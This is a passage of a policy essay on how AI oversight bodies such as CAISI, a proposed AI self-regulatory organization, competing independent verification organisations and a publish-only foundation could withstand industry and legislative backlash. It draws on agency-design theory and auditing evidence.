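Concentrated costs are still a good reason to expect backlash. In June 2026 Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, and the government lifted it in less than three weeks. The people the order was meant to protect from cyberattacks had no comparable presence in the talks. This fits Olson's theory about who organises, though it does not mean the order was justified.

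Frontier AI developers can organise against an oversight body more easily because there are so few of them. Thirty-two companies and trade associations had to work together against the FTC's proposal on children's advertising, while an agreement among four or five AI companies would cover much of frontier development. Rivalry may sometimes divide them, because an order against one company's model can send customers to its competitors. They are therefore more likely to unite against a rule that burdens them all equally than against an order aimed at one company.

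AI bodies also depend on yearly funding in the same way as older ones. Congress can cut CAISI's budget without deciding whether any model is safe, and the center has no fees or endowment to fall back on. The Atlantic Council already considers it underfunded for a larger role in reviewing models.

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research is probably a better comparison for CAISI than the FTC or the Supreme Court. Congress cut the agency's budget after back surgeons campaigned against one of its guidelines, even though the guidelines were not binding.

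CAISI is also weaker because developers can refuse to give it their models, whereas the surgeons could not stop the agency from reading published medical studies. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if sharing it can lead to restrictions. A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings may therefore be able to weaken the center without help from Congress.

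## Designs meant to withstand backlash, and the case against insulation

Several proposals in 2026 tried to avoid CAISI's dependence on yearly funding and developers' cooperation by placing much of the oversight work outside government.

### A self-regulatory organization for AI

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers and answers to the SEC. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) works out a version for AI in detail. Google and Demis Hassabis have backed similar bodies, and in July the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

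Under Thomas's plan, every American developer with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join the self-regulatory organization (SRO). Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The SRO's staff would test models before release, including those a company uses only internally. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

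A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the oversight body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. This would stop any single developer from becoming the main funder. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

Congress could not defund this SRO by cutting an appropriation, and the Senate could not disable it by refusing to confirm governors. But the supervisor would have to approve every SRO rule before it took effect, and Thomas would build the supervisor out of part of CAISI, inside the Commerce Department. If the supervisor still depended on appropriations, a limitation rider could forbid it to spend money on approving new rules, which would keep the SRO from changing its rules even though its levy continued.

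The supervisor would also answer to the president, approve the SRO's budget and be able to veto new governors. The SEC used similar powers to change the PCAOB's leadership after Congress failed to abolish that board.

### Competing private assessors

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes to separate measuring AI systems from deciding what to do about them. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set standards for measurement, competing IVOs would test the models, and government would decide whether to fine a developer or stop a release. An IVO that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Because several organisations would hold the evidence, an administration could not suppress a finding by closing one office, and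 states could act on it if the federal government did not.

Wilf-Townsend expects less, calling private assessors "at least a partial buffer". Politicians would influence them mainly when granting or reviewing licences, rather than day to day. Long licences and a formal procedure for ending contracts would make sudden dismissals harder but would also weaken public control.

A reader commenting on Freedman's article doubted that the Commerce Department would have waited for IVOs to agree before restricting Anthropic's models in June, and asked what would make an administration respect a measurement it disliked. Freedman relies on the assessors' credibility, which may keep a finding in public view but cannot make officials act on it.

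*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that state laws offer independent verification organisations (IVOs) uneven protection. Illinois's annual audits do not start until 2028, and Connecticut's pilot allows at most five IVOs. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official status as IVOs, but no developer has to use one. Freedman counts Virginia among the states that have established independent verification, although its law only orders a study.

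The Illinois legislature could repeal the state's audit requirement for developers, and Congress could preempt it. Where audits aren't required, developers need another reason to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed protecting developers who opt in from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A legislature could withdraw that protection too, and the assessors might then lose their clients even if they kept their licences.

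### A body that only publishes

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small foundation that would have no power over anyone. It would ask AI developers, and organisations that fund or use AI, three questions: who inside can stop a dangerous decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check. The foundation would then publish a judgment on whether each answer was adequate. An adequate answer would name a person, a date and a number, and say whether anyone had used or tested the power to stop a decision.

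Five to seven members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove someone. AI developers and large investors would pay into a common fund, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of it. The foundation would need two years of funding in hand before publishing its first judgment, so a funder could not respond to it by cutting off the next month's salaries.

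The 20% limit requires at least five contributors. If there were exactly five and one left, at least one of the remaining four would have to exceed the limit to cover the full bill. The foundation would therefore need several investors to contribute, as well as the few frontier developers.

One model for the proposed foundation is Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that gives public opinions on proposed laws. It cannot stop a law, but a government that ignores its advice must do so openly. Because the foundation would receive no public money, it would be harder to attack than the American health agency that lost a fifth of its budget after publishing advice on back pain. But developers could refuse to answer its questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that voluntary arrangements will not bind unwilling developers, and that lasting oversight will need laws on licensing, reporting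 and penalties.

| Legislative instrument | SRO | Competing IVOs | Publish-only foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut or limitation rider | Blocked, except against the supervisor | Blocked, except against CAISI | Blocked |
| Override of one ruling | Open | Open for the government's decision; the finding survives | Nothing to override |
| Jurisdiction stripping | Open: exempt some developers or risks | Open: end the duty to be assessed | Nothing to remove |
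| Preemption | Not a threat to a federal SRO | Open against state schemes | Little effect |
| Abolition | Open: repeal the law behind the levy and membership | Open: withdraw licences | Difficult, especially if the foundation is abroad |

### Constitutional limits on private power

American courts restrict the powers that Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an SRO's rules cannot bind anyone until a government agency approves them. Thomas notes that some courts have also indicated that the agency must be able to change the rules.

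Congress ran into this problem with horse racing, which has had its own SRO since 2020. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the SRO because the FTC, which supervises it, could not rewrite its rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the following month. In 2024 the same court struck down the SRO's enforcement powers, although another appeals court had upheld them, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the court to reconsider. Also in 2024, a court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A developer could object in the same way if an AI SRO blocked a model while the supervisor was still considering an appeal.

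It is also uncertain whether the president could remove the SRO's governors. In 2010, the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB's members as government officers despite the board's private status. A court might treat an AI SRO differently because it would mostly choose its own governors, whereas the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members.

The doctrine works against the purpose of the self-regulatory organization (SRO), because the more control officials must have over its rules, the more chances a president or Congress has to influence those rules. Thomas would let the supervisor change the rules only on listed subjects, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

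Freedman argues that IVOs avoid the problem because they only measure, while officials make the binding decisions. That answer works if officials can reject a finding in practice. If a law automatically banned any model that failed an IVO's test, the IVO would in effect decide which models people could use.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Organisations paid by the audited company carry out most outside audits of algorithms today, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues compare these auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to give generous ratings.

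The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, where factories paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on two years of work with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing rules, dishonest auditors could lose their certificates, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

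The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
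- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so it did not come from choosing more honest firms.

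About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Accurate audits might have achieved little if the regulator had been unable to punish violations.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not test whether a levy would survive opposition from the companies paying it. The engineers could remeasure the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. AI evaluators have no equally settled measurement to repeat, and the model may have changed by the time they repeat a test.

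Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the IVOs. But only a law can make companies pay, and a legislature can repeal it. A voluntary fund would avoid this danger but let companies leave after an unwelcome finding.

Developers control access as well as money. Outside evaluators usually see a model on the developer's terms, one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They propose a single multi-year agreement covering both funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rules for individuals, including a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company.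 Neither measure would help an auditor whose own AI tools run on the audited company's model, since the tools and the model are likely to share blind spots, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns.

### The democratic objection

If all these protections worked, a legislature would find it hard to correct an overseer's mistakes, and sometimes it would need to. The saccharin moratorium was probably better policy than the FDA's proposed ban, and Congress could impose it only because it had the power to overrule the FDA.

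Mistakes are especially likely in the early years of AI oversight. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models yet, and they want any new body to call its first evaluations provisional. Strong insulation would protect those early judgments at the time when the people making them knew least.

Insulation can also protect a lax overseer from reform. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the independent ones. On a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry governors could therefore block any candidate they thought too strict. If developers came to dominate the board, the governors' protection from removal would stop reformers, as well as hostile politicians, from replacing them. An independent majority offers only limited reassurance, because its members' conflicts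 of interest can change over time.

The objection would still have force if the overseer never made a technical error. A test may show that a model can help someone attack a power grid, but how much of that risk people should accept in exchange for better medicine or cheaper software depends on values. Citizens who dislike the overseer's answer should be able to remove whoever gave it. A legislature that makes its own answer permanent also takes the choice away from future voters. Wilf-Townsend, who favours private assessors, considers complete independence neither achievable nor worth seeking.

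Defenders of insulation can reply that legislatures often hear more from well-organised companies than from voters. They can also argue that a legislature can lift an excessive restriction later but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. But without some limit, the second argument could justify putting almost any safety agency beyond democratic control.

The objection to insulation is much stronger against protecting an overseer's mandate than against protecting its findings. Legislators have a better claim than an assessor to decide how much risk is acceptable, but not to say what a test found. Democratic principles do not require an assessor to change a measurement because a majority dislikes it.

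### Weakness written in from the start

Choosing the right design for an agency is not enough, because its opponents will help write the law. The political scientist Terry Moe argued this in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Supporters of a new agency usually need votes from people who do not want it to work. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on the chapter, these opponents ask for procedures that let them appeal and delay, and for arrangements that let politicians intervene.

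Moe thought supporters also damage their own agency. They know they may lose the next election, so they write rigid instructions and limit political control, even where a more flexible agency would do the job better. In one of Moe's examples, the workplace safety agency OSHA, labour unions worried about future governments imposed awkward requirements, while business won a structure that scattered the agency's functions. In the 1970 law, Congress assigned rule-writing to the Labor Department, research to a separate institute and appeals to a separate commission.

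Moe's argument makes the features of a new AI law hard to interpret. Public comment, written reasons and court review can protect an SRO from a political supervisor, but they also give developers more ways to delay a rule. California's voluntary scheme for IVOs may be a cautious first step or the result of pressure to leave developers free, and the law's wording alone is not enough to tell which.

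Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, questions the idea that insulation secures a policy after its supporters lose power. A new majority that can pass laws can also repeal the insulation. Lewis argues that agencies protected from presidents last longer because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants. If so, insulation from the president would be useful to an AI overseer, but there is little reason to expect that the overseer could resist a Congress determined to weaken it.

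### Renewal dates, reasons and supermajorities

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It makes legislators reconsider a body even if no one has proved that the body failed, which partly answers the democratic objection. But it also gives the body's opponents more power. The earlier scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (the strictest possible) can illustrate this.

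Suppose the House wants a policy with a strictness of 2, the Senate and the president both want 5, and an overseer sets it at 5. Under a permanent law, the Senate and the president would block any weaker policy. If the overseer's charter expires and its rulings lapse with it, policy falls to 0. The House prefers 0 to 5, because 0 is two points from its ideal and 5 is three. It can therefore refuse to renew the charter unless the others accept a policy below 4. They would probably agree, because even 3 is much better for them than 0.

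A legislature could avoid this by requiring a review every few years but letting the overseer continue unless both chambers and the president agreed to change it. Supporters would then have to defend the overseer's record in public, but a single opponent could not close the overseer by refusing to act. The publish-only foundation has a narrower sunset clause, which would dissolve it if no developer or investor had taken part after two years.

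A milder protection would require a legislature to publish its reasons before narrowing an overseer's powers, along with an outside opinion on those reasons, much as Sweden's Council on Legislation (Lagrådet) comments on bills. This would make it easier to tell a legitimate correction from backlash. Legislators can invent respectable reasons, and a later law can usually remove the requirement, but published reasons at least give journalists and opponents claims to check.

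Supermajority rules give a regulator more protection but are harder to establish. If Congress passed an ordinary law saying that only two-thirds of each chamber could weaken an AI regulator, a later Congress could repeal that law by a simple majority. The Senate's 60-vote threshold already gives American agencies some of this protection, as long as the Senate keeps it and the provision weakening an agency does not qualify for budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. A constitutional rule would last longer, but if it required two-thirds of the Senate to approve changes, 34 senators could block any change to a failing regulator.

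Britain's Parliament cannot bind its successors in this way. Lewis cites work by Moe and Michael Caldwell suggesting that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems protect policies in other ways, such as delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and helping beneficiaries organise.

AI overseers could try the same approach in either country. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to serve both developers and organisations that use AI in hiring, health care and other work. Hospitals and banks that relied on these assessments would have a reason to defend the assessors, and they are already organised enough to lobby. They might also object to the cost, so the assessments would have to be useful enough to justify it.
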